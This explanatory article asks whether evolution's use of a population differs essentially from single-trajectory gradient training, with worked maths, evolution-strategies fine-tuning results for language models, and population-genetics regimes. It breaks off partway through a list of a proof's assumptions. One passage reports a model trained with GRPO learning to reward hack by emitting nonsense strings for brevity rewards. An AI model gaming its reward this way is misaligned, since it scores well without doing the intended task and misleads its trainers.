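# Population Search and Single-Trajectory Gradient Training: Is the Population an Essential Difference?

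## What does it mean that evolution searches with a population and gradient training does not?

Natural selection and gradient descent both produce things that work well without anyone designing them. In natural selection, some organisms leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents, so living things come to suit their surroundings. Gradient descent trains almost every modern neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. It repeatedly nudges those numbers in whatever direction reduces the program's errors. People often compare the two, and soon notice that selection works on many organisms alive at the same time, while gradient training usually works on one network.

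### Natural selection in three conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions for evolution by natural selection, in what *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process. The members of a population differ from one another (variation), those differences affect how well they survive and how much they reproduce (differential fitness), and parents that contribute heavily to later generations tend to have offspring that do the same (heredity). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. A population in this sense is a set of variants that exist at the same time and can differ in how many copies they leave.

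Lewontin's minimal case is two strains of bacteria with different division times, growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and they start in equal numbers. After an hour the fast strain has grown eightfold and the slow one fourfold, so the fast strain makes up two thirds of the flask. After three hours it makes up eight ninths. Because the strains never run short of food, Lewontin held that competition for a scarce resource is not integral to the argument. The fast strain's share grew without any bacterium turning into a faster one.

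### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a model predicts y from x using the formula a·x + b, where a and b are its parameters. The training data are four (x, y) pairs: (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 7) and (0, 1). Both parameters start at 0, so the model predicts 0 for every x. The loss measures the model's error as the average squared difference between the predicted and true values of y. Mini-batch training computes the loss on a few randomly drawn examples at a time instead of on all of them. If the examples drawn are (1, 3) and (2, 5), the predictions are too low by 3 and 5, so the loss is (9 + 25)/2 = 17.

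Calculus gives the gradient, which is the slope of this loss with respect to each parameter: −13 for a and −8 for b. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter a little would lower the loss. The algorithm multiplies each slope by a small number called the learning rate, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the parameter, so a becomes 1.3 and b becomes 0.8. The loss falls from 17 to about 1.7 on the two drawn examples, and from 21 to about 2.2 on all four. The other two examples would have given slopes of −21 and −8, and the slopes for the full set are the average of the two draws, −17 and −8. Each mini-batch therefore approximates the right direction. The method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because the mini-batches are drawn at random.

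This step replaces one pair of numbers, (0, 0), with another, so nothing in it corresponds to the two strains in the flask. The mini-batch only loosely resembles a population, because it is a sample of data whose examples leave no copies. Training a large network involves the same arithmetic with billions of parameters. The network's successive settings trace a single path, so "single-trajectory training" here means any training that keeps one parameter vector (the full list of settings) and moves it in successive gradient steps.

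The biologists Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, called Darwin's principle variational: a collection changes because the proportions of its types change, while its individual members need not change at all. In a transformational process, each individual itself changes. They knew of no variational historical process other than the evolution of living things. Training a network by gradient descent is clearly transformational, but some machine learning methods are variational in this sense. Genetic algorithms, as Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe them, score a population of whole networks and create the next generation by adding random noise to the weights of the best performers, and they can learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent does.

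### The claim in debates about AI risk

The contrast matters in arguments about advanced AI because evolution is a precedent for a blind optimising process producing minds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use that precedent to argue that an AI trained toward one goal may end up pursuing another, just as humans use contraception even though selection shaped them for reproduction. The strength of this argument depends partly on how similar evolution and gradient training are.

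On the online forum LessWrong, where much of this argument takes place, someone suggested that evolution might be the better analogy for deep learning, since natural selection only climbs hills without looking ahead. A commenter replied that the analogy was not very natural. The first difference the commenter listed, in brackets, was that evolution is population-based and deep learning is not, but the commenter did not explain what follows from this.

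A fuller version appears in the discussion under *Optimisation*, a post that distinguishes processes that select outcomes from processes that predict them, and classes gradient descent as selection. One reader objected that gradient descent has "no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition". Another answered that the pool is all the small steps available from the current position, and that the slope of the loss determines which one is taken. This is partly right, because the slopes −13 and −8 do summarise how neighbouring settings would have scored. But those neighbours never exist, so none of them can survive and turn out to be useful later.

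Longer treatments mostly emphasise differences other than the population. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, stresses how small the genome is. Everything that selection built into human ancestors had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, roughly 750 megabytes, and it accumulated at a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent computes a slope for each of billions of parameters on every batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. In their example, genes for real friendliness were a compact way of making an ancestor who looked friendly, whereas gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns and need not take that shortcut.

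In this argument, population size affects the number of bits gained per generation, because those bits come from some organisms out-reproducing others, but it doesn't affect the size of the genome. In the simplest case, picking one parent out of two conveys at most one bit, and picking one out of a thousand conveys about ten. Adding organisms therefore helps with steeply diminishing returns, and no realistic number of them closes a gap as large as the one the supplement describes.

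Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a different use of the analogy, the conjecture that AI capabilities will leap suddenly, as human capabilities did. Pope attributes the human leap to the two levels at which humans were optimized. Evolution adjusts genomes once a generation, while each brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, and death then erases nearly all of that learning. Culture let people pass some of it on. AI developers have no such waste to recover, because they put their computing power into one big model instead of splitting it across millions of tiny runs. Those millions of runs would be a population, but the argument doesn't depend on their number, because death would erase learning just as thoroughly in a lineage with one parent and one child per generation.

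*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, proposes dog breeding as a closer match than natural evolution because breeders and AI developers both choose the environment in which they select. It adds that gradient descent has an advantage over breeding, since it adjusts every weight directly while a breeder has to wait for a lucky mutation. Breeders work with populations just as nature does, so the reply apparently does not treat the population as the obstacle to the analogy. Despite this difference, theorists have also derived formal links between evolution and gradient training under simplifying assumptions. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a result by Kucharavy and colleagues in which an evolutionary algorithm becomes equivalent to SGD in a limit, and Frank writes natural selection and SGD as special cases of one equation.

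### What counts as a member

Lewontin's conditions apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, not only to organisms. He applies them to RNA molecules, cell organelles, cells and whole populations. Because the conditions are this general, the claim that gradient training has no population is harder to assess than it sounds.

If each member of the population is a whole model, an ordinary training run has a population of one. If each member is a training run, a laboratory that repeats a run from several random starting points has a small population until it picks the best result. A member could also be a neuron, a single unit of the network, and one layer may hold thousands. Or it could be a solution inside the network, since the same weights may hold two partial ways of getting the same answer while training strengthens one of them. A reader of *Optimisation* suggested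 something close to this, that gradient descent puts selection pressure on circuits already present in the random starting weights. Another reader replied that, as far as they knew, this was false.

A population, however, needs more than members that exist side by side. Lewontin describes a view of life's origin in which the early ocean held many different organic molecules, but none served as a template for making more of itself, so there was no heredity and natural selection was impossible. Neurons in a layer also coexist and differ, but ordinary gradient training copies none of them, so anyone who calls them a population has to say what takes the place of copying.

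### Four jobs that a population does

Populations do several separate things, and gradient training might replace one of them and lack another.

One job of the population is to estimate which direction is better, which it can do without calculus by comparing variants. In the two-parameter example, a copy of the model with a raised to 0.1 has a loss of 15.725 on the first mini-batch, and a copy with b raised to 0.1 has a loss of 16.21. Dividing each change from the original loss of 17 by 0.1 gives slopes of about −12.8 and −7.9, close to the exact −13 and −8 from calculus.

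A population also contains differences that can become useful when conditions change, which biologists call standing variation. Lewontin cites test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA molecules copied themselves in the presence of a chemical that slows copying. Ordinary molecules and a resistant mutant both doubled every minute without the chemical, but when it was present the ordinary molecules took 4.1 minutes and the mutant took 2.0. A few resistant molecules could therefore remain in the mixture without a disadvantage, and their share would start to grow as soon as the chemical was added. By contrast, a single model keeps no copy of an old setting once it has moved away from it.

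Copying can change the relative frequencies of variants that are far apart. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses word ladders to show how hard it can be to move between distant points in small steps. Changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at every stage, means going through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, and for other pairs of words no ladder may exist. A population that already contains both words needs no ladder, because TAIL can become more common by leaving more copies than HEAD. This can happen quickly. In Lewontin's example of evening primrose pollen, where one gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 in fertilisation, the inferior gene's frequency falls tenfold in about 2.3 generations.

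Finally, an individual's success in a population can depend on which others are present. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness when it also depends on how common the others are. Some fungi, for example, carry many nuclei in one shared cytoplasm. In Lewontin's account, a nucleus with a certain mutation can replicate only if the nutrient adenine comes from outside, but two nuclei with different mutations of this kind can both replicate, because each supplies the enzyme that the other lacks. The presence of others can also do harm, as in a fight or a game of chess. Lewontin thought that selection of this sort was common and might be the rule. In the worked example, by contrast, the setting (0, 0) has a loss of 17 on its mini-batch whatever other models exist.

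### A test for "essential"

For any of these jobs, the population is essential if removing it changes what the process can find or what it rewards, and incidental if a single trajectory could do the same job.

Arthur gives a clear case in which the population is incidental. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin's 1985 claim that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Arthur does not dispute this, but argues that adaptations can also build up in other ways, which need neither a population nor reproduction. The example is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels and a line from *Hamlet* as the target. Trying one random combination per second would take about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it lands on its correct letter, the search takes about ten minutes, with one lock and no offspring. Adding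 more random guesses helps far less than keeping the correct letters. A billion guesses can be expected to hit a target of about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion guesses each would reach only about twelve.

Arthur counts SGD as the same kind of cumulative process, while granting that the gradient biases its variation. But the lock is an easy problem. It has a fixed target and a single peak, and each correct letter is worth keeping whatever the other wheels show, so a stock of alternatives adds nothing. In the word puzzle, by contrast, the population already contains TAIL. If no ladder leads there, a lone walker that changes one letter at a time never reaches it. In the fungus, removing one kind of nucleus stops the other from replicating, even though the other's genes haven't changed. The population is therefore essential to what can be found in the puzzle and to what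 succeeds in the fungus.

"Find" has to mean find in a feasible time, since blind guessing would eventually open the lock. Short of such extremes, the amount of computing power used does not count. If a population reaches the same result as a single trajectory with ten times the computing power, or a tenth of it, the population is still incidental by this test, even if the difference matters a great deal in practice.

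## How does a population estimate a gradient?

When some variants leave more copies than others, the average of any inherited trait shifts toward the values of the more successful variants. For example, if three equally common variants have trait values −1, 0 and 1 and leave one, two and three copies respectively, the average trait rises from 0 to (−1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6, or 1/3, among the six copies.

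The shift equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by the average fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the products are −1, 0 and 3, which average 2/3, and the average trait is 0, so the covariance is 2/3. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives 1/3 again. Biologists call this rule the selection part of the Price equation, and it holds whenever copies inherit the trait unchanged.

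How far selection moves the average depends on how spread out the population is. Suppose the three variants sit closer together on the same slope, at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with fitnesses of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The average now moves by only 1/12, a quarter as far. On a straight slope, the covariance is the slope times the trait's variance (its average squared distance from the mean), so halving the spread quarters the shift. If all members are identical, the covariance is zero and the average doesn't move, however steep the slope. Selection on a spread-out population is therefore a kind of gradient step, with the population's variance acting as the learning rate. In continuous time, with a fixed set of variants, the same rule describes replicator dynamics, in which each variant's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the average.

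### The evolution strategies estimator

Evolution strategies (ES) are algorithms that use this effect on purpose. The original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, 2026). Modern versions keep one parameter vector θ, the centre. At each step they make N copies of it, add random noise to each copy, score the copies, and move the centre in the direction of the noise added to the high-scoring copies. Copy i has parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a vector of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise.

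What ES climbs is the average score over all possible perturbations, E[f(θ + σε)], where f is the score. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the standard derivation of its gradient. Think of the average as a sum over every possible setting x, with each score f(x) weighted by how likely the noise is to land there. Moving the centre changes no score, only the weights. The weight of x is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²), and its derivative with respect to θ is the same weight multiplied by (x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ is σε, that factor is ε/σ. Hence

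gradient of E[f(θ + σε)] = E[f(θ + σε) · ε] / σ

The right-hand side contains no derivative of f, so the algorithm only has to average f · ε/σ over its N copies. Because the noise has mean zero, E[f · ε] equals the covariance between score and noise. The centre therefore moves for the same reason that the average of a population moves under selection.

A textbook slope estimate would use each copy's improvement over the centre instead of its raw score. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the two estimates differ only by noise that shrinks as 1/√N. Many versions eliminate this noise by testing mirrored pairs, ε and −ε.

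For example, let f = −θ1² − θ2², which peaks at (0, 0), and put the centre at θ = (1, 0) with σ = 0.1. The exact gradient there is (−2, 0), so θ1 should fall and θ2 should stay the same. The noise ε = (1, −1) produces a copy at (1.1, −0.1), which scores −1.22. The mirrored noise (−1, 1) produces a copy at (0.9, 0.1), which scores −0.82. Multiplying each score by its noise and averaging gives (−0.2, 0.2), and dividing by σ gives the estimate (−2, 2).

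Only the first component of this estimate is correct. The better copy had a lower θ1 and a higher θ2, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which change helped. The pair ±(1, 1) produces the same two scores, −1.22 and −0.82, but gives the estimate (−2, −2). The average of the two estimates is (−2, 0), the true gradient.

### Error, dimension and population size

With more parameters, each comparison mixes the effects of more changes. In a 100-parameter version of the example, f is minus the sum of the 100 squares, and the centre is at 1 in the first parameter and 0 in the other 99. Each entry of ε is +1 or −1 at random. Each mirrored pair then gives −2 for the first parameter, which is correct, and either +2 or −2 for each of the others, where the correct value is 0. Averaging over N pairs leaves the −2 unchanged and shrinks each wrong entry to a typical size of 2/√N. Together, the 99 wrong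 entries make an error of typical length 2√(99/N), while the correct part has length 2.

The centre scores −1. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, its expected score is:

| Mirrored pairs | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −4.60 |
| 10 | −1.04 |
| 30 | −0.77 |
| 300 | −0.65 |
| exact gradient | −0.64 |

The score curves downward in every direction, so error in the gradient estimate lowers the score by causing sideways drift. Once the error is small enough, adding more copies barely helps.

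The other remedy is to take smaller steps. With a single pair and a learning rate of 0.005, the expected score after one step is −0.99, a slight improvement, and the next step can use a fresh pair. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) proves a general version for scores that vary continuously. If the total number of pairs is fixed and the learning rate grows in proportion to N, the expected movement and the accumulated noise are the same for every N, as long as the slope stays roughly constant along the way. Under these conditions, testing a thousand pairs one after another does the same job as testing them all at once.

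For bell-curve noise and a constant slope, Dailey and colleagues derive the same ratio of error to signal, √((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the population size. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, the ratio is about 15,000. Making the error as small as the signal would take roughly as many copies as there are parameters. Gradient training avoids this problem because backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing slopes in a neural network, finds every slope in one backward sweep.

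### How many copies does a language model need?

In September 2025, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used ES with 30 copies to fine-tune (train further) language models of up to 8 billion parameters, although a ratio of 15,000 looks hopeless. For years before that, few researchers had tried ES on large models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues report that earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million parameters. That figure may be too high for one of the works they cite, Salimans and colleagues (2017), whose largest population was 1,440 according to Sarkar and colleagues. By either figure, the population shrank while the models grew about a thousandfold.

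The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to make a model's rewarded answers more likely. Every method used the same total number of scored sample answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

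| Model | Before training | Better of PPO and GRPO | ES, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used one setting for all the ES runs, which makes the result stronger, though it covers only one task. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found the reverse order for single answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO raised the 1.5B Qwen model from 70.3% to 78.1%, and ES raised it to 73.2%.

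Dailey and colleagues set out to explain why 30 copies are enough. Their explanation, like the one in the 100-parameter table, is that sideways error matters only where the score curves. Most directions in a large trained model are apparently so flat that the model can move a long way along them without getting worse. They took checkpoints from a Qwen 2.5 7B run on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, drew 30 separate updates at each population size, and measured how much each one improved the model. The gain levelled off at around 30 copies, although the updates kept getting shorter as the population grew and more of the error cancelled.

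Ba and colleagues found evidence of the same flatness. Their ES-trained models ended up 41 to 44 times farther from their starting parameters than the GRPO-trained ones, but resetting most of the smaller changes to zero did little harm to performance on the trained task.

In the Sudoku runs, all 30 copies scored worse than the centre for most of training, yet the centre kept improving. The same happens in the 100-parameter example, where every copy scores either −1.8 or −2.2, against −1 for the centre, because curvature lowers each copy's score by 1. The gap of 0.4 between the two groups still shows which way θ1 should move. In high dimensions, bell-curve perturbations all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by similar amounts, which preserves their ranking.

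Two further experiments by Dailey and colleagues distinguish this process from survival of the fittest. Training made much less progress when the noise was small enough for some copies to beat the centre, because random bumps in the score swamped the real differences. When they moved the centre toward the single best copy, scaled down to the length of a normal update, the centre improved less than with the weighted average of all 30. ES gets its direction from comparing copies, including bad ones, and works even if no copy beats the centre.

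The useful part of each plain ES update is tiny at this scale because of the √(d/N) problem. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this makes direct ES ineffective and unstable in language models, and proposes searching a much smaller space of directions instead. But a tiny useful part makes ES fail only if the rest of the update does harm, and the Countdown and Sudoku runs suggest that it mostly doesn't.

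Ba and colleagues found that a larger model needed a smaller population, so the required population does not simply grow with the number of parameters. After 300 updates on GSM8K, a 0.5B model had an average reward of 0.44 with 8 copies, 0.49 with 16, and 0.53 with either 32 or 64. A 3B model had an average reward of 0.89 with 8 copies and 0.90 with 16, 32 or 64. The researchers suggest that larger pretrained models have more helpful perturbations close by.

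A network trained from scratch has no such helpful surroundings to start from, because its weights are random. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train a small language model from scratch, with six layers and 8-bit integer weights, using populations from 2 to 1,048,576. To make the large populations practical, they built each perturbation from thin matrices that a graphics processor can apply to many copies of the model at once. A population of 2 did far worse than the large ones on the same data. The best run reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better), against 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. This shows that ES can pretrain a model, but it is weak evidence about which method is better, because the two networks had different designs. The largest population also used about 180 times as many processor hours as the backpropagation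 run. That doesn't count against ES under the test for "essential", which ignores compute, but it does explain why nobody pretrains large models this way.

### Failures with very small populations

ES fine-tuning often collapses with only a few copies. In July 2026 Cho and Han traced one kind of collapse to the way many implementations normalise rewards, although the more obvious explanation is that so few copies carry too little information. At each step, these implementations subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation, so that the typical reward is always the same size.

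With four perturbed models in two mirrored pairs, each pair yields one number, the difference between its two scores. After normalisation the two numbers are always +1 and −1, whether they were originally far apart or nearly equal. Raw ES takes smaller steps when the models' scores hardly differ, while the normalised version takes a full-sized step every time, even when the difference is due to chance.

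Cho and Han ran both versions with two mirrored pairs on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K and TREC, which involves sorting questions by type, and answers counted as either right or wrong. With normalisation, accuracy fell toward zero in all six combinations of model and task. Without it, none collapsed and five improved, with the 1.5B model reaching about 55% on GSM8K. The 0.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K stayed flat, probably because the model was too weak at the task to begin with.

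They also checked whether the copies carried any information. When a batch of 16 questions is scored only as right or wrong, the two copies in a pair often get the same score, which gives no information about direction. For the 1.5B model, 19% of pairs tied, so both pairs would tie in fewer than 4% of steps, far too rarely to cause the collapse.

Normalisation isn't always harmful, since Ba and colleagues got higher rewards with it than without it in their comparison. It does the most harm with two pairs, where it removes both the scale and the relative sizes of the differences. With more pairs, it preserves the relative sizes.

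### Optimising a cloud of models

The ES formula gives the gradient of the average score over a cloud of perturbed models, which can differ from the gradient at the centre. Suppose a narrow peak scores 10 but drops to 0 if the model's single parameter moves by more than 0.01, while a broad hill scores 6 over a wide range. With σ = 0.1, only about 8% of perturbations stay on the peak, so its average is about 0.8, compared with 6 for the hill. The hill therefore ranks higher under the ES objective, whereas exact gradient ascent that started on the side of the peak could climb it and stay there.

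In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), Lehman, Chen and colleagues argued that ES does not aim to estimate the gradient at any single parameter setting. They trained networks of up to about 167,000 parameters with ES and with finite-difference gradient estimates. The ES networks lost less performance when random noise was added to their parameters.

How much this matters depends on the size of the cloud. In d dimensions, a typical perturbation has length σ√d. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as models grow, the ES update converges to the plain gradient. If σ shrinks exactly as fast as 1/√d, the update keeps some effects of the score's curvature. The fine-tuning runs on 7-billion-parameter models used σ = 0.001, which makes a typical perturbation about 84 units long. Copies at that distance scored visibly worse than the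 centre, so the cloud was too large to treat as a single point.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the cloud also protects against reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in unintended ways. They rewarded a 7B model for brief answers. GRPO sometimes learned to emit short strings of nonsense symbols unless it was also penalised for drifting from the original model, while ES gave sensible answers without the penalty. Their explanation is that models near a hacked solution seldom score well. The training set had only two prompts, though, and the Sudoku runs fit the explanation poorly. In those runs, noise made little difference to the average score before training but lowered it sharply afterwards, so ES had moved the model to a place where perturbations hurt more, partly because a better model's score has further to fall.

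A single trajectory can also climb the cloud's average score. When f has a gradient, the gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients at the perturbed settings. A trainer can therefore add fresh noise to one model's weights before each step, compute the gradient there by backpropagation, and apply it to the original weights. Over many steps this follows the same slope as ES, with one model in memory. The preference for broad hills comes from the noise, which can be added with or without a population.

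### Coverage of solutions

ES and reinforcement learning differ in the range of problems a model can solve when given several tries. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics problems, using models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning was often ahead for a single answer, but on GSM8K ES typically caught up at two answers and led from there. When k was large, several models scored lower after reinforcement learning than before it, which never happened with ES.

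Across three test sets, the ES-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 84 problems that the original model had failed and failed 24 that the original had solved. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 52 that the original had failed and failed 106 that it had solved.

Hayes and colleagues work in the same laboratory as several of the researchers behind the Countdown result, but Ba and colleagues, at other institutions, found a similar pattern the same month. Averaged over six test sets, GRPO raised a 3B Llama model's single-answer accuracy from 44.1% to 47.1% but lowered its pass@32 from 78.6% to 77.0%. ES raised single-answer accuracy to 45.9% and pass@32 to 80.4%. The advantage of ES was smaller in other tests. On harder mathematics with a 1.5B model, GRPO raised pass@32 to 78.0% and ES raised it to 78.9%. For a 7B Qwen model, ES slightly lowered single-answer accuracy.

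Ba and colleagues suggest that a population might help because variety among models widens coverage, even when their average ability is the same. If one model has a 90% chance of solving a problem and another has a 10% chance, taking one answer from each gives a 91% chance that at least one is correct. For two answers from a single model with a 50% chance, the figure is only 75%. But ES returns only the central model, which gains from this variety only if the update preserves what the copies could do. Their proof has to assume that it does.

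ES and GRPO also differ in ways other than the population of perturbed weights. GRPO samples many answers from one model and makes the rewarded ones more probable, which tends to concentrate the model on a few kinds of answer. To isolate the effect of the population, one would have to add weight noise to reinforcement learning and keep everything else the same. Without that experiment, the coverage results are good evidence that the two methods behave differently, but they only weakly support the claim that the population is the cause.

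### What happens to the copies

In ES no copy has offspring. The algorithm uses the scores to compute a new centre, then draws the next set of copies around it. In the two-parameter example, the copy at (0.9, 0.1) was among the best of the four. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the centre is at (0.8, 0). No later copy descends from the one at (0.9, 0.1), and the algorithm keeps no record of its position.

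Qiu and colleagues take this as far as is practical. Each of their processes holds one model, adds noise to it layer by layer, scores it, and subtracts the same noise before testing the next perturbation. Only each perturbed copy's score and the random seed that regenerates its noise remain, and neither is needed after the update.

ES passes only a single parameter vector from one step to the next, as ordinary gradient training does, so it has no lineages and no standing variation. Natural selection can use up the variation it acts on, whereas ES generates new variation at each step with a random number generator, at a scale the programmer chooses.

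## When does an evolving population act like a single searcher?

A natural population can come close to having a single current state, as evolution strategies do after each update, even though no rule discards the copies. If beneficial mutations are rare enough, each one dies out or spreads to every member before the next successful one appears. Between one spread and the next, nearly all members share one genotype, so the population moves through the possible genotypes one mutation at a time, like a single searcher.

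The biologist John Gillespie described this single-walker regime, technically called strong selection, weak mutation, in the 1980s. According to *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023), Gillespie assumed that adaptation begins when the environment changes, and that it starts from a genotype that was already very good under the old conditions. Few mutations can improve such a genotype.

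### The fate of one mutation

Even a beneficial mutation usually dies out while it is rare. Suppose carriers leave an average of 1.02 offspring for every one that other members leave, an advantage of s = 0.02. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the first carrier has a 36% chance of leaving none.

In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the probability of fixation, the event that one variant's descendants make up the whole population. For a single new mutant among N individuals with one copy of each gene, it is

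(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

With s = 0.02 and N = 1,000, the formula gives 3.9%. When s is small and Ns is large, it is close to 2s, here 4%. To derive this approximation, let p be the chance that a mutant's line survives for good. The line dies out only if every offspring's line dies out, so 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p), and for small p the solution is about 2s. Population size doesn't appear in the approximation because a line is at risk mainly while it has few copies. With s = 0.02, a line that reaches 100 copies has a 98% chance of taking over.

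If each individual has a chance U per generation of acquiring a beneficial mutation, NU such mutations arise per generation and a fraction 2s of them succeed, so the average wait for the next successful one is 1/(2sNU) generations. A successful mutation then takes about (2/s) ln N generations to spread through the population, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about e^s per generation and has to go from roughly 1/N to roughly N.

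The table applies these formulas to two populations with s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶.

| | N = 1,000 | N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next successful mutation | 25,000 generations | 2.5 generations |
| Time to fixation | about 700 generations | about 1,600 generations |
| Successful mutations arising during one fixation | 0.03 | about 640 |

The small population spends most of its time waiting for the next mutation that will take over, so it acts like a single searcher. In the large population, hundreds of mutations are spreading at once, each of which would have taken over without the others.

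The ratio of the fixation time to the wait is 4NU ln N, which doesn't depend on s. At this mutation rate, the ratio reaches 1 at about 25,000 individuals. Strong selection also requires Ns to be well above 1, so the single-walker regime here covers only populations from a few hundred to a few thousand, a narrow range that bacterial populations far exceed.

In a large asexual population, two beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals cannot combine in one genome, so their lineages compete until only one remains. Biologists call this clonal interference. According to *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, it lowers each mutation's chance of fixation and slows adaptation compared with a single-walker model that has the same parameters. It also favours the mutations with the largest benefits, whereas a single walker takes whichever successful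 mutation arises next.

### Lenski's bacteria

The best evidence on how real populations behave comes from an experiment that the microbiologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each population started from a single cell, so all its variation came from new mutations. Every day a researcher moves one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria grow back to about 500 million cells in 6.6 generations. By late 2025 the populations had passed 82,000 generations, according to the project's website, The LTEE.

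Lenski recalls thinking, in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, that such modest populations might fall into the single-walker regime, which would have made each sweep easy to see in the fitness measurements. Beneficial mutations turned out to be far too common for that. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (Izutsu, Lake and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 1.7 beneficial mutations per million genomes, with an average advantage of 1.2% in the ancestor. With these figures and only the 5 million cells that survive each dilution, the formulas above give a new successful mutation every 5 generations and a fixation time of about 2,600 generations.

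*Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* reports that none of 51 sampled cells carried a particular beneficial mutation at generation 500, 14 of 31 carried it at generation 1,000, and 29 of 30 at generation 1,500. For the mutation to spread from one cell to 45% of the population within 1,000 generations, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers must have grown by more than 1% per generation on average. Over the next 500 generations, it grew by only about 0.7% per generation. The samples are small, but clonal interference should cause such a slowdown, because a growing share of the remaining non-carriers have beneficial mutations of their own.

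Izutsu and colleagues simulated the experiment with the estimated mutation rate and with one 170,000 times lower. At the low rate, most populations had no surviving beneficial mutation after 1,500 daily transfers, and those that improved usually did so in a single jump. At the estimated rate, every population adapted. Each population started as two halves with different neutral markers. By the time one marker disappeared, most genomes with the other marker usually carried at least two beneficial mutations. In more than 10% of runs they carried three or more, and in one case seven.

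The two regimes should also produce different results in the laboratory. In the simulations, populations adapted fastest with eightfold daily dilution when mutations were rare and with 100-fold daily dilution when mutations were common. Izutsu and colleagues then grew 48 populations for 150 days. Those diluted 100-fold or 1,000-fold gained more fitness than those diluted eightfold, as the simulations with common mutations had predicted.

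Lineages in Lenski's flasks can delay one another, and some also coexist for a long time. Li and Barton (2024), in *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, cite sequencing by Good and colleagues that found competing lineages in nine of the 12 populations, some of which coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. In one population, most cells evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium, while a minority without that ability persisted beside them for over 10,000 generations before dying out. Such long coexistence usually requires frequency-dependent fitness, in which each type does better when it is rare. These populations searched from two positions at once, as well as carrying many candidates for the next step.

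### Sourbut's proof

In Kimura's formula, a mutation's chance of spreading rises with its advantage. That is enough to make a single walker's average step follow the gradient of fitness. Oliver Sourbut, a researcher in AI safety, worked this out as a proof and has used it to defend comparisons between evolution and gradient training. The proof rests on six assumptions:

1. Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
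2. The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population alternates between one parent and two offspring.
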